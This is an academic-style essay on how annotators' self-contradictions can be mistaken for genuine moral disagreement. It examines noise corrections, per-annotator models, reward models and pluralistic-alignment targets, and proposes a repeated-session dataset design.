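Few annotators label the same item often enough for individual estimates, so Gordon and colleagues pool items with similar label splits. One of their datasets, from Google's Jigsaw unit, has 1.8 million online comments that annotators judged toxic or not toxic, with about 100,000 repeated labels. For comments with 55% to 60% "toxic" labels, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so p_flip is 17.6%.

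The second step corrects the split. If p is the observed share for one of two answers, the estimated share of people whose primary label it is will be:

p* = (p − p_flip) / (1 − 2p_flip)

If this is negative, they set it to zero. For a comment that 60% of annotators called toxic, p* is about 65%. They then draw ten labels for each comment from the corrected split and score a classifier against those labels instead of the majority label.

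Their score is ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The paper's headline fall from 0.95 to 0.73 compares two different classifiers. The best published model scored 0.95 against majority labels, while an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority answer scored 0.73 against the corrected labels. Gordon and colleagues treat 0.73 as the best possible score, although a model that gives graded scores could in principle rank comments better than one that only says yes or no. They also tested one actual model, whose score fell from 0.973 to 0.726.

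The imaginary classifier scored 0.70 against the raw labels, uncorrected for flips. Removing the estimated noise therefore made up only a small part of the shortfall, which seems to support the view that most disagreement about toxicity is genuine.

On a comment with a 60/40 split, two different people disagree 48% of the time. If repeated labels from the same person disagree 29% of the time, about 60% of the variance is within-person. The corrected split of 65/35 doesn't show this because every annotator is counted by her primary label, however weakly she leans toward it. Someone who would call the comment toxic 82% of the time therefore counts fully as a person who finds it toxic.

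In the population with 30 steady yes, 30 steady no and 40 wording-led annotators, re-asking with a random wording gives r = 20%, so p_flip is 11% and the corrected split is still 50/50. The method in effect treats the annotators as two camps that give their usual answer 89% of the time, although 40 of them have no usual answer. If every annotator answered by coin toss, p_flip would be 0.5 and the formula would divide by zero.

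Gordon and colleagues tested the method on 2,662 cases in which an annotator had labelled the same comment at least three times, taking the most frequent answer as the primary label. The correction closed about 36% of the gap between the classifier's ROC AUC on single labels and its ROC AUC on these primary labels.

#### Flip rates without repeated labels

For datasets with no repeats, Gordon and colleagues estimate p_flip with a matrix approximation called singular value decomposition. They arrange the labels in a table with a row for each annotator and a column for each item, and look for a few patterns that account for most of the labels. They use these patterns to predict each annotator's label from the labels of people who tend to answer as she does. If the predictions matched everyone's primary labels, every mismatch between a predicted and a recorded label would be a flip, so they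 use the error rate as the estimate of p_flip.

| Dataset | p_flip from repeated labels | p_flip from the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 0.122 | 0.163 |
| Adult content on web pages | 0.054 | 0.226 |
| Credibility of news articles | no repeats | 0.302 |

On adult content, the matrix estimate is four times too high. The noise correction has its largest effect on the credibility dataset, where it raises the hypothetical classifier's accuracy from 49% to 63%, but that dataset has no repeats to check against.

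The matrix treats a person's steady views as noise when they don't resemble anyone else's. Gordon and colleagues admit that it handles such outliers badly. In a moral dataset, these might include an annotator who accepts euthanasia but condemns every white lie, someone with unusual personal experience of the situation, or the only member of a small religious community in the pool. In the extreme case, section three's example of 100 annotators whose firm views follow no pattern, the matrix would treat about half of their answers as flips, although every annotator would give the same answers next week.

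Repeated labels reduce this problem but don't remove it, because Gordon and colleagues apply one pooled flip rate to everyone who labels a similar item. If 10% of annotators call a comment toxic and the pooled rate is also 10%, the corrected share is zero. The correction removes the dissenters even if they would have repeated their answer and the flips came from other people.

### Noise and subgroups

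In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) try to protect minority views by using annotators' known backgrounds. Their statistical model assumes that each subgroup has one true label for each item. Each annotator has a certain chance of giving her subgroup's label, and otherwise she "spams", picking an answer out of habit regardless of the item. The model estimates the subgroups' labels and the annotators' reliability together, from one answer per person and item. If nobody recorded the annotators' backgrounds, researchers can group people who label similarly.

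Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 500 items, five labels per item, and 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. They varied how many items divided the groups and how often annotators spammed. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' labels. Majority voting and four older statistical methods missed more of the minority's labels as the groups disagreed on more items. NUTMEG's accuracy for the minority fell by about 4% on average as the spam rate rose from 0 to 25%.

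This is a clear improvement if the members of each group really do agree. In the simulation they do, because annotators follow their group's label whenever they aren't spamming. Ivey and colleagues accept that real groups probably vary more, but defend the assumption as a useful simplification.

This model also handles lone dissenters poorly. Suppose Ines is the only member of her group who thinks Dana's lie was wrong, and she would say so every week. The model can only treat her answer as spam. If she often differs from her group, it will rate her as unreliable and give less weight to her other labels too. If a group splits evenly between two settled views, the model can still assign only one true label, so it has to treat half the group's answers as spam.

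NUTMEG and the matrix approximation both estimate whether an answer is steady from whether similar people give it. That is a reasonable guess when no other evidence is available, but similar people don't always share moral views. Asking Ines again would test directly whether her answer is steady.

### A minimal design for a new moral dataset

Researchers can measure wavering in a moral dataset without repeating every question. Suppose 200 annotators judge 100 items, each with two wordings that state the same facts.

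| Session | Questions for each annotator | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| First | All 100 items | Chosen at random for each item |
| Second, at least a week later | 20 of the items | The same as before for 10, the other wording for 10 |
| Third, at least another week later | Only items on which the annotator's answer changed | The same as in the first session |

In the second session, every annotator should answer the ten items whose first-session answers split most evenly, plus ten drawn at random for that annotator from the remaining 90. In each set of ten, five items should keep the wording the annotator saw first and five should switch to the other wording. For each shared item, 100 people then answer the same wording twice and 100 answer both wordings.

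If the true values of S and D are 10% and 30%, their margins of error for a single shared item are about 6 and 9 percentage points, respectively. These estimates are rough, but precise enough to distinguish an item on which two groups consistently disagree from one on which most people waver. The random repeats give average rates for the other 90 items to within about 2 or 3 points, or somewhat more if a few erratic annotators account for many of the conflicts.

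The same data test Goldin and Reck's fourth assumption. If wording A never makes anyone less likely to say yes, the share of people who say no under A and yes under B can't exceed S/2, except by chance. A larger share means that some annotators react against the wording.

The third session helps distinguish lasting changes of mind from random answers. It also helps identify wording-led annotators, who should return to their first answer because the session repeats the first wording. After this session, researchers can show annotators their own conflicting answers and ask whether one was a slip. This has to come last because it may change how people answer afterwards.

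At these rates of self-contradiction, the second session adds 4,000 answers to the original 20,000 and the third adds about 800, a total increase of 24%. The dataset should store every answer separately with a pseudonymous ID, the wording, the item's position in the session and the date.

Researchers can then check whether the people whom a statistical model treats as noisy actually waver. They should use the randomly chosen repeats to estimate how common wavering is. If they re-asked only about answers to which the model assigned a low probability, they would overestimate it, because those answers are more likely than average to be flukes.

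## What learning-from-disagreement models make of wavering annotators

Few datasets follow a design like this, so models of disagreement usually learn from only one answer per person and item. They can still find patterns in a person's answers across many items. Whether they mistake wavering for disagreement depends on the type of model and on whether each person saw one frame or several.

Xu and Jurgens sort the models into families. The oldest dates from 1979 and assumes that each item has one hidden correct label, so it counts any other answer as an annotator's mistake. If half of the annotators consistently reject Dana's lie, such a model has to treat one half or the other as unreliable. Newer models give each annotator a separate output or set of numbers, and the field is moving towards predicting the whole distribution of answers. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding by Abercrombie and colleagues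 that annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. But the general training objectives they give for the newer families have no separate term for self-contradiction, whereas the measurement model of Chew and colleagues does.

### Models that predict only the split

A soft-label model learns to predict an item's soft label from its text. Uma, Almanea and Poesio (2022), in *Scaling and Disagreements*, describe the usual loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. For a yes-or-no question it is:

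loss = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

Here p is the share of annotators who said yes and q is the model's predicted probability of yes. The loss is smallest when q equals p, so an even split trains the model to predict 0.5, whether the annotators formed two steady camps, changed their answers with the wording, or answered at random. The prediction doesn't describe individuals, so the mistake arises only if someone takes the 0.5 to mean that the public is divided.

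Uma and colleagues tried to make a model adapt to the kind of disagreement in its data by adding a second set of weights. These weights estimate from the text how uncertain an item's label is, and the model spreads its prediction more evenly across the answers when that uncertainty is higher. This worked well on datasets where the answer options overlapped so much that annotators chose between them more or less at random, but it didn't work at all on subjective judgments such as offensiveness, where answers depend partly on people's politics. So random and systematic disagreement seem to affect training differently. However, the comparison is between whole datasets whose main source of disagreement was already known, so it can't show which kind of disagreement a particular item has.

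Reward models face the same problem. They score a chatbot's possible replies, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot on people's preferences. The standard version, called the Bradley–Terry model, gives each reply a a score u(a) and assumes that people prefer a to another reply b with this probability:

P(a over b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

Replies with equal scores produce an even split. The formula therefore treats every split as wavering by people who share one set of values and find the two replies about equally good. If two camps strongly prefer opposite replies, the model still gives both replies the same score. Perspectivist researchers are right to object, since the model assumes that the disagreement they want to study doesn't exist.

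Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, drop the assumption of a single set of scores and let a reply's score also depend on "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the annotator's judgment but is missing from the model's input. Their examples include the annotator's identity, the day of the week and random noise in how she evaluates each reply. They prove that standard training ranks replies by how often each one beats the others, averaged over the hidden context. A reply that half the annotators always prefer therefore ranks the same as one that every annotator prefers half the time.

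Their method predicts a range of scores for each reply. A wide range suggests that some hidden context matters, but doesn't show what it is. They tested the method on chatbot data that combined comparisons from two groups of raters. One group was told to prefer helpful and honest replies, and the other to prefer replies that did not go along with harmful requests. The method detected the conflict. The two instructions differ in more than their frame, but the example shows that a wide range can come from what researchers asked as well as from what people value.

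### Models that predict each annotator

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, built a model with one output per annotator. A shared language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and a small layer for each annotator turns those numbers into that person's predicted label. If yᵢⱼ is annotator i's label for item j, qᵢⱼ is the prediction and ℓ is the error on one label, training minimises the sum over all the labels in the dataset:

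loss = Σ ℓ(yᵢⱼ, qᵢⱼ)

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested it on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled as hate speech or not. A majority vote over the 18 outputs predicted the annotators' majority label slightly better than a model trained on majority labels did. The F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms and have a maximum of 100, were 59.5 and 57.3. They also found that the majority-label model's results varied more between runs. They suggest that modelling each annotator's "presumable internal consistency" could make predictions more stable, but say this needs further investigation.

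With enough data, the model's output for a steady annotator will match her pattern of answers. For a coin-tosser, the best prediction is 0.5 for every text. The same is true for a wording-led annotator if researchers draw the wording at random for each item and don't give it to the model, because her identity doesn't help the model predict which wording she read.

These models can mislead when researchers turn the predicted probabilities into labels. Suppose everyone has a 60% chance of saying yes to a certain text. Two people will disagree 48% of the time, but yes is the more likely label for each of them, so the model predicts a unanimous yes. If everyone's chance is close to 50%, small errors in the predicted probabilities determine who is labeled yes or no, and the annotators may appear to fall into two camps.

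Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues measure the model's uncertainty by how much the labels it predicts for different annotators vary. This measure tracked actual disagreement better than standard uncertainty measures did. But they define actual disagreement as the share of yes labels multiplied by the share of no labels, p(1 − p). This is the total variance, and wavering contributes to it as much as opposed views do. A separate model that predicted disagreement directly from the text did about as well, so the result is not evidence that the 18 outputs captured 18 points of view.

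### A frame that looks like a perspective

A separate output layer needs many labels from each person. Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, use an annotator embedding instead, which is a list of numbers that the model learns for each person. The model adds this list to the numbers that represent the text and passes the sum to a classification layer that all annotators share. The loss has three parts, with λ and α setting the weight of the last two:

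loss = prediction error + λ × size of embeddings + α × contrastive loss

The size penalty stops the model from fitting an elaborate embedding to a few labels. The contrastive loss moves two annotators' embeddings closer when the annotators give a text the same label, and further apart when they give it different labels.

On a dataset of offensive tweets, the model with embeddings had an average F1 score per annotator of 69.7, compared with 61.9 for a model with separate output layers and 66.8 for one that predicted the majority label for everyone. The model with embeddings also scored highest on the other two datasets, which covered irony and toxicity.

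If the shared layer is a simple linear one, like the layer in their majority-label model, an annotator's score for "offensive" is:

score = w · text + w · annotator + b

The middle term is the same for every text, so it reflects how readily this person calls things offensive. It also includes anything else that shifts all of her answers in one direction, such as the wording of the question if she saw only one version.

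In the worst case, a hundred wording-led annotators judge many stories about kind lies. Half always read a wording that favours yes, and the other half one that favours no. Two annotators agree exactly when they read the same wording, so the contrastive loss produces two tight clusters of embeddings. The model then predicts everyone's answers to new stories perfectly, but every prediction would be wrong if the two groups swapped wordings. A researcher who didn't know about the wordings would report one camp that tolerates kind lies and another that condemns them.

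The table shows the best accuracy a model could reach on new items if it were given the annotator's identity but not the wording she read, assuming that the two steady camps divide predictably across items.

| Population | Soft label | One wording per person | Wording drawn at random for each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steady camps | 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Wording-led | 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| Coin-tossers | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

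This argument is about what an embedding can store, not whether any existing dataset contains such clusters. Mokhberian and colleagues allow for something similar when they say that similarities between annotators may come from shared demographics or from the conditions under which people received the prompts. A team could easily give each person a single frame by accident, for instance by rewriting its instructions halfway through a project and recruiting new workers for the second half.

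Grouping annotators doesn't remove the risk of mistaking frame effects for differences between people. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators by how often they agree and models each cluster. This gave better predictions than majority labels or separate models for each person. But a cluster's model has more labels to learn from than one person's model, which can improve its predictions regardless of why the cluster's members agree. If each person saw only one frame, the clusters might separate people by the frame they saw.

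Random wavering is less dangerous. An annotator who answers at random can seem to have a leaning in a small sample. In the toxicity dataset that Mokhberian and colleagues used, annotators gave an average of 35 labels, and someone tossing a coin for each could easily say yes to anywhere between 12 and 23 of them. The size penalty shrinks these chance leanings, and any that remain will not predict the annotator's answers to new items. Random wavering therefore worsens predictions for individuals, as in the kidney study, but it rarely creates false camps that would survive a test on new items.

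Annotator embeddings may not distinguish someone who answers at random from someone with firm but unusual views. To find out what their embeddings captured, Mokhberian and colleagues added 16 artificial annotators, eight who always gave the majority label and eight who never did. The embeddings of the two sets ended up far apart, and those of the real annotators also varied with how often they matched the majority. A random annotator and one with unusual views may match the majority equally often, so their embeddings could be similar. Mokhberian and colleagues acknowledge that they don't separate labelling noise from natural disagreement.

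### Predicted jurors and written profiles

In *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), whoever runs the classifier chooses the make-up of a jury, such as six women and six men. The system then repeatedly draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts how each would rate the item and combines the predictions into a verdict. When 18 online community moderators designed juries to judge toxic comments, their choices changed 14% of the classifications. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on merged labels.

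The improvement could come from real differences of opinion, but some of it may come from how people use the scale. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which just shifting each annotator's predicted ratings up or down by a fixed amount made predictions for individuals far more accurate.

The system can also show how many juries with the same make-up would have ruled differently. These juries differ only in which people are drawn, so the count leaves out the chance that the same people would change their votes. Suppose everyone in the pool has a 60% chance of calling a comment toxic. If the system predicts each juror's most likely vote, every simulated jury will unanimously vote "toxic". A real jury of twelve would produce a majority for "toxic" only about two times in three.

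Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, describe each annotator in words. One language model reads some of a person's past ratings and writes a short account of the values that might explain them. Another reads this profile and predicts the person's other ratings. They measure how useful a profile is by how much it reduces the prediction loss:

usable information = loss without the profile − loss with the profile

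On the four larger of Sorensen and colleagues' six datasets, the best profiles kept more than 70% of the usable information in the ratings they summarised. That 70% is a share of what the past ratings could predict, which may be much less than all the variation between people. Sorensen and colleagues say in a footnote that each person has a single correct answer to predict only insofar as people are consistent with themselves.

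A language model would probably write a plausible profile for a coin-tosser, but the profile wouldn't help to predict new ratings. For wording-led annotators who each saw only one wording, a profile could be as informative as for members of two steady camps. The model might write that someone "forgives lies told out of kindness" when she was lenient only because she read the version that mentions the friend's feelings first. A written profile is therefore more misleading than an embedding because, unlike a list of numbers, it looks like a moral view.

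### Scores that reward reproducing the wavering

Researchers often judge a model by how closely its predictions match the raw split between annotators. Weerasooriya, Ororbia and colleagues (2023), in *Disagreement Matters*, treat the truth about an item as the distribution of labels that a whole population of annotators would give. They openly say that this ignores the near-certainty that some annotators are unreliable. One of their measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted shares q match the observed shares p:

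KL = Σ p log(p / q)

Suppose that 30 of a hundred people always accept an act, 10 always reject it and 60 answer at random, accepting it half the time. The soft label is 0.6, although 75% of the people with a steady answer accept the act. A model that predicts 0.6 gets a perfect score of zero, while one that predicts 0.75 gets a penalty of 0.054. This scoring is reasonable if the aim is to forecast the next batch of labels, but it penalises a model for removing the wavering and doesn't reward it for identifying which part of the disagreement would persist if the same people were asked again.

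Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) examine several such scores in *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*. Their data consist of 1,482 tweets about vaccination and immigration that five annotators judged for enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. One score measures how far the predicted probability is from the share of votes. It follows the 2025 report on LeWiDi, a series of shared tasks on learning with disagreement. They point out that a model that predicts about 0.5 for every tweet does well on divisive tweets by this measure, even though its predictions don't depend on what the tweets say.

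Pastor and Oostdijk also built a model, betabin, that learns from the number of votes instead of a single soft label. It predicts which way readers will lean and gives its confidence in that prediction. Its average distance from the vote share was 0.282, compared with 0.323 for ordinary soft-label training, while F1 hardly changed. However, they accept that the votes alone aren't enough to distinguish valid differences of interpretation from inconsistent annotation.

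They therefore propose another score, which uses each annotator's voting history. For every vote they calculate two numbers:

surprise = |vote − predicted probability|

deviation = 1 − how often this annotator votes this way when the other four votes are similarly divided

The score is the rank correlation between the model's error on each vote and how unusual that vote was for the person who cast it. Betabin scored 0.239, compared with 0.205 for soft-label training and 0.112 for training on majority labels.

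This improves on matching the raw split, because it doesn't treat all minority votes alike. But if someone wavers often, her minority votes count as expected, while a considered exception by someone who usually agrees with the others counts as unusual. Pastor and Oostdijk acknowledge that regular voting is only a proxy for a stable perspective, and that an unusual vote isn't necessarily a lapse.

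One of Pastor and Oostdijk's annotators shows how hard the voting histories are to interpret. This person voted against the other four 16.5% of the time when they were unanimous, and against the majority 16.3% of the time when they split three to one. They take the similar rates as a sign of a stable, independent standard. But someone who normally agrees with the majority and clicks at random on a third of the tweets would also dissent about 17% of the time in both situations. The tweets on which the other four split evenly are better evidence. This annotator found an enthymeme in 64% of those, more than anyone else did, which suggests a real leaning.

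### What successful prediction shows

Defenders of these models can fairly reply that random wavering is unpredictable. If knowing who the annotator is improves predictions for items outside the training data, annotators must differ in some way that carries over from one item to the next. Sorensen and colleagues found that a rater's past ratings significantly improved predictions on all four of their larger datasets.

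Mokhberian and colleagues have similar evidence about people who often disagree with the majority. On the offensive tweets, a model that predicted the majority label was 0.14 less accurate for the quarter of annotators who matched the majority least often. Embeddings halved this gap, and they reduced the gap on the toxicity data from 0.20 to 0.05. If these annotators had been answering at random, embeddings would not have made their labels easier to predict.

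Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, make the case most directly, using the labels and written explanations from VARIERR NLI. They trained a classifier to recognise which of the four annotators had written a response, after removing as much of the item's own content as they could. On new items, it was right 57.3% of the time from one response and 96.4% of the time from the average of 50 responses by the same person, compared with 25% for guessing. They also shuffled the annotators' names within each item 5,000 times, and found that the real annotators differed from one another in their writing substantially more than the shuffled ones did.

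Random wavering can't explain these results. But the annotators are recognisable partly by their style, since one wrote the longest explanations and another used more words like "might" and "I". A person could be easy to recognise from her writing and still change many of her labels a month later. The four annotators also used the labels in different proportions, which is closer to a difference in judgment. Still, we can learn little about how steady moral answers are from four people judging whether one statement follows from another.

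Accurate predictions can also put a lower limit on how much people differ. Suppose a model gives half of the annotators an 80% chance of accepting Dana's lie and the other half a 20% chance, and both figures are right. Differences between people then account for at least 0.09 of the total variance of 0.25. The other 0.16 might be wavering, or it might come from people like Ines, whose firm view of this lie can't be predicted from her other answers. In the second case the model understates the disagreement, an error that critics overlook if they worry only about false camps.

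But this lower limit applies only to the conditions under which people answered. When researchers set aside items at random for testing, the answers to them usually come from the same sessions as the training data. An annotator in a strict mood that day will be predictably strict on both sets. If she also saw only one frame, its effect will be just as predictable.

Researchers can test for the effect of mood by holding out a whole later session. To test for the effect of the frame, they can train the model on people's answers under one wording and predict the same people's answers under another. Members of steady camps would remain predictable, while accuracy for the wording-led annotators would fall from 100% to zero. The two wordings can come from different items, so researchers don't need to ask anyone the same question twice if the wording of each item was chosen at random and recorded.

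## What aggregation and pluralistic alignment should do with each

Developers usually merge everyone's answers into an average or a majority verdict. This works well for random wavering but badly for frame dependence if all the annotators read the same wording.

### New people or repeated answers

Suppose n people each judge an item m times, on different days, and the researcher draws the wording at random each time. The average of all their answers estimates p, and its variance is:

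between-person part / n + within-person part / (n × m)

In the population of 30 annotators who always say yes, 30 who always say no and 40 whose answers depend on the wording, the variance between annotators is 0.15 and the average variance within an annotator is 0.10. The table shows three ways to collect 200 answers.

| Design | From differences between people | From changes within people | Variance of the average | Margin of error |
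|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 people, once each | 0.00075 | 0.00050 | 0.00125 | 7 points |
| 100 people, twice each | 0.00150 | 0.00050 | 0.00200 | 9 points |
| 20 people, ten times each | 0.00750 | 0.00050 | 0.00800 | 18 points |

Adding new people improves the average more than asking the same people again. New people reduce the error from both differences between people and people changing their answers, while repeated answers reduce only the second. But if 200 people answer once each, the researcher can't learn that 0.10 of the variance comes from people changing their answers.

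Having a few people answer twice makes the average only slightly less precise. If 190 people answer and ten of them answer twice, the variance of the average is only about 4% higher than if 200 people each answered once. Ten repeats reveal almost nothing about one item, but a dataset with 100 such items would have a thousand. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, which in their example adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

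The formula also helps to interpret the kidney study. In the second controversial comparison, participants chose patient A 52.9% of the time, and Boerstler and colleagues say that participants' instability makes it hard to be certain that A is the preferred patient. The result is uncertain, with a margin of error of about 11 points, but wavering accounts for only 3–6% of the variance of the average because each participant saw the comparison 10 to 20 times. The rest comes from sampling only 52 people.

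### A majority that depends on the wording

All of this assumes that the researcher draws a wording separately for each answer. If 70% of a population would say yes to wording A but only 30% to wording B, and everyone reads the same wording, the majority verdict depends on which wording the researcher used. Adding people doesn't change that.

If everyone reads wording A, adding annotators makes the team more confident in a verdict that the other wording overturns. Five randomly chosen annotators will produce a majority for yes about 84% of the time, and 101 will do so almost every time. A replication with the same wording would confirm the result and add to that confidence.

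If a researcher tosses a coin to choose one wording for everybody, the variance of the average is:

0.04 + 0.21 / n

The 0.04 comes from the choice of wording and doesn't shrink as n grows. With six or more annotators, it is larger than the other term.

Ghafouri and colleagues discuss the view that inconsistencies average out over many judgments. This is roughly right for random wavering. People who answer at random pull the average towards 50%, but in a large sample they don't change which side has the majority. The effect of a wording doesn't average out if everyone sees the same one. The remedy is to use more wordings, even if each person still answers only once.

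### Three forms of pluralism

Some researchers would rather not merge the answers at all. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that training on an average preference treats human variation as noise. They define three ways in which a model can be pluralistic:

- An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.
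- A steerably pluralistic model faithfully follows a chosen perspective, such as a philosophical school or the outlook of a particular group.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

The first might suit a chatbot that gives advice, the second a product that users can customise, and the third a simulation of public opinion. All three base their targets at least partly on what people say, so wavering can distort each of them.

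#### Listing the reasonable answers

Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. Suppose a hundred wording-led annotators judge Dana's lie, with half reading each wording. Both verdicts get 50% support, so users of an Overton model would read that some people accept the lie and others reject it. The reasons given for each verdict may be good, but the two groups don't exist. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has to avoid false balance, but here that would only add a misleading statistic.

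Using a single wording would be no better. They also count an answer as correct if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it, so the correct answer about Dana would be whichever verdict that wording favoured.

Unstable answers can also create a minority view that nobody holds, like the 10% dissent that appeared when 80 annotators always accepted an act and 20 followed the wording. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe two scores for an Overton model:

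coverage = human-supported views that the model gives / all human-supported views

validity = human-supported views that the model gives / all views that the model gives

If the researcher treats both answers as human-supported, a model that says only "acceptable" gets a coverage of one half. If she counts only views that somebody holds steadily, the same model gets full coverage, and a model that lists both answers gets a validity of one half. The scores therefore depend on whether she removed the unstable answers first. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to give several perspectives directly, and such a model could learn to present views that nobody holds.

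#### Steering towards a camp with no members

When people's answers depend on how a question is worded, models of individual annotators can cluster them by the wording they read. A developer who finds such a cluster might name it "tolerant of kind lies" and offer it to users as a setting. The setting would then represent a moral position that no one in the cluster actually holds, because their answers would change with the wording.

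Wu and Bodhwani warn that a component inferred from people's choices may predict those choices well without matching any real group. They recommend checking that it survives resampling, works on new questions and adds something to simpler descriptions of people. The false camp could pass these checks if each annotator always read the same wording. They also recommend checking the interpretation with people. That would expose the mistake if the researcher showed the camp's supposed members the other wording.

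Steering a model toward a moral view doesn't always require a real group that holds it. Someone who wants the best case for kind lies, or a strict Kantian view of them, can use the answer regardless of how many people hold that view. But it is a mistake to tell users that such a setting represents actual people.

#### Matching the population

Wu and Bodhwani define the target for a distributional model as the share of people in group g who give answer y to question x. This leaves open whether wordings A and B count as the same question. If they count as different questions, the model should say yes to A and no to B in the wording-led population. This suits someone using the model to try out a survey, since real respondents would do the same, but it is bad in an adviser because the advice would depend on how the user phrased the question.

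If the two wordings count as the same question, a model that reproduces the population's answers should say yes half the time to either one, which nobody in the population does. It should also say yes half the time if half the population always says yes and the other half always says no. A user who asked twice could then get opposite answers, even though no one in the population ever changes theirs. Sorensen and colleagues accept that this randomness is undesirable when developers need tight control over a model's behaviour.

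### Different remedies

When Ines and Tom disagree about lying, each will still hold the same view next week, and whoever is overruled will still object. A developer can present both views, look for a compromise or hold a vote. Wu and Bodhwani point out that knowing what people believe doesn't settle which of these to choose. A tool for public deliberation might give extra space to neglected arguments, while a fairness policy might put the worst-served group first.

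If wording-led annotators voted, whoever wrote the question would determine the result, and the annotators have no opposing views to reconcile. The developer should ask each annotator under several wordings and report how many change their answer. For the mixed population, "30% accept the lie under both wordings, 30% reject it under both and 40% switch" is much more useful than a soft label of 0.5. If most people switch, the developer can decline to treat either verdict as the public's view.

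If only the overall share matters, an average is enough for random wavering. An annotator who wavers because she is indifferent may be content with either outcome. But Boerstler and colleagues point out that the two kidney patients are not indifferent, and recommend repeating the questions before basing any policy this important on people's answers.

One good objection to treating the kinds so differently is that inconsistent answers can still reveal a weak preference, as Ghafouri and colleagues accept for someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts. The 75% describes the person if those contexts are different days. If they are four wordings of the question, it also reflects which wordings the researcher chose, and four new ones could change it to 50%. The percentage means more if the wordings are a fair sample of how people ask the question.

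Another reply is that better noise models could handle the problem, since researchers can already give each annotator and each item its own parameters. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is possible, but say that a single noise scale cannot distinguish answers that carry no information about values from answers that are informative only under a given frame. They also say that standard noise models are badly suited to their finding that inconsistent annotators are more lenient. This second point is weak, because a model can include a leniency parameter that can correlate with noisiness. The stronger response is that no model can estimate these parameters from one answer per person to one wording without making assumptions about who resembles whom. If researchers collect repeated answers, a richer noise model is a sensible way to use them.

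Perspectivists may reply that wavering itself deserves representation. Vincent Sartori was torn over guaranteed incomes, so a model would misdescribe him if it put him in either camp or discarded his answers. An Overton model's response could include the fact that many people feel torn about the question and explain why. To justify that statement, researchers need evidence that people are torn and not just inattentive. Asking for reasons would help, as would offering an "unsure" option, which Ghafouri and colleagues recommend.

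### Which verdict to follow

A personal assistant or a medical decision aid has to act on one person's views, so it can't average out her wavering by pooling her answers with other people's. Keswani and colleagues ask whether a system should follow the earlier answer, the later one, their average or neither when she has said both yes and no.

She gave her first answer before fatigue or earlier questions could influence it, but also with the least practice. Her latest answer is better if she has learned something since, but not if she has only become tired.

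Averaging one person's answers makes sense if her priorities are stable and only her answers vary. Keswani and colleagues found 55 participants who roughly fit this description, with unsteady answers but steady models. Pooling their sessions should give a better estimate of what they care about. Another 153 participants were unsteady on both measures. If their priorities really changed, an average could describe priorities they never held. However, they also answered faster than the 55, so some of the apparent change may reflect less careful thought.

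Methods for handling changing preferences also assume an explanation for the change. Keswani and colleagues mention one that gives recent choices more weight, which suits a person who has changed her mind, and another that resists noisy labels, which suits a person who answers erratically. Choices alone don't show which is the case, so Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

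The system could also show her both answers and follow the one she endorses on reflection. Keswani and colleagues think that following the preference a user considers right would increase her trust. Asking seems the best default when the person is available. But people may reach different conclusions depending on where they start, and some will remain undecided. A chatbot can then explain both sides without giving a verdict, but a hospital still has to give the kidney to somebody, so it needs another basis for the decision, such as medical criteria or the views of people whose answers are steady.

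### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues examined how removing people who waver before merging everyone else's answers would affect judgments of harm. They used the ratings in *PluriHarms*, for which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had every annotator rate the same 150 requests.

The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Across annotators, inconsistency correlated with average rating at −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators shifts average ratings by over 13 points and flips the majority harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

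Both figures seem to overstate the effect of filtering. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, so keeping only the consistent half would raise the overall average by half of that, or about 6.6 points.

The simulation repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and counted a rating above 50 as a verdict of "harmful". Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half flipped 11. If the simulation covered all 150 prompts, filtering for consistency flipped 11.3% of the verdicts. The published figure is close to the total for both halves, 28 of 150. Even a random half of the annotators would flip some close verdicts, so the effect of consistency itself is less than 11.3%. Still, a change in one verdict in ten would matter to anyone building a safety filter.

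#### Noise or leniency

Whether those flips are improvements depends on what the inconsistency measure captures. Without repeated requests to compare, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests into themes, such as child harm and privacy. For each theme in which an annotator had rated at least five requests, they calculated:

inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / variance expected in random sets of her ratings

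The ratio is near zero when she rates all requests in a theme alike, and near one when knowing the theme doesn't help predict her ratings.

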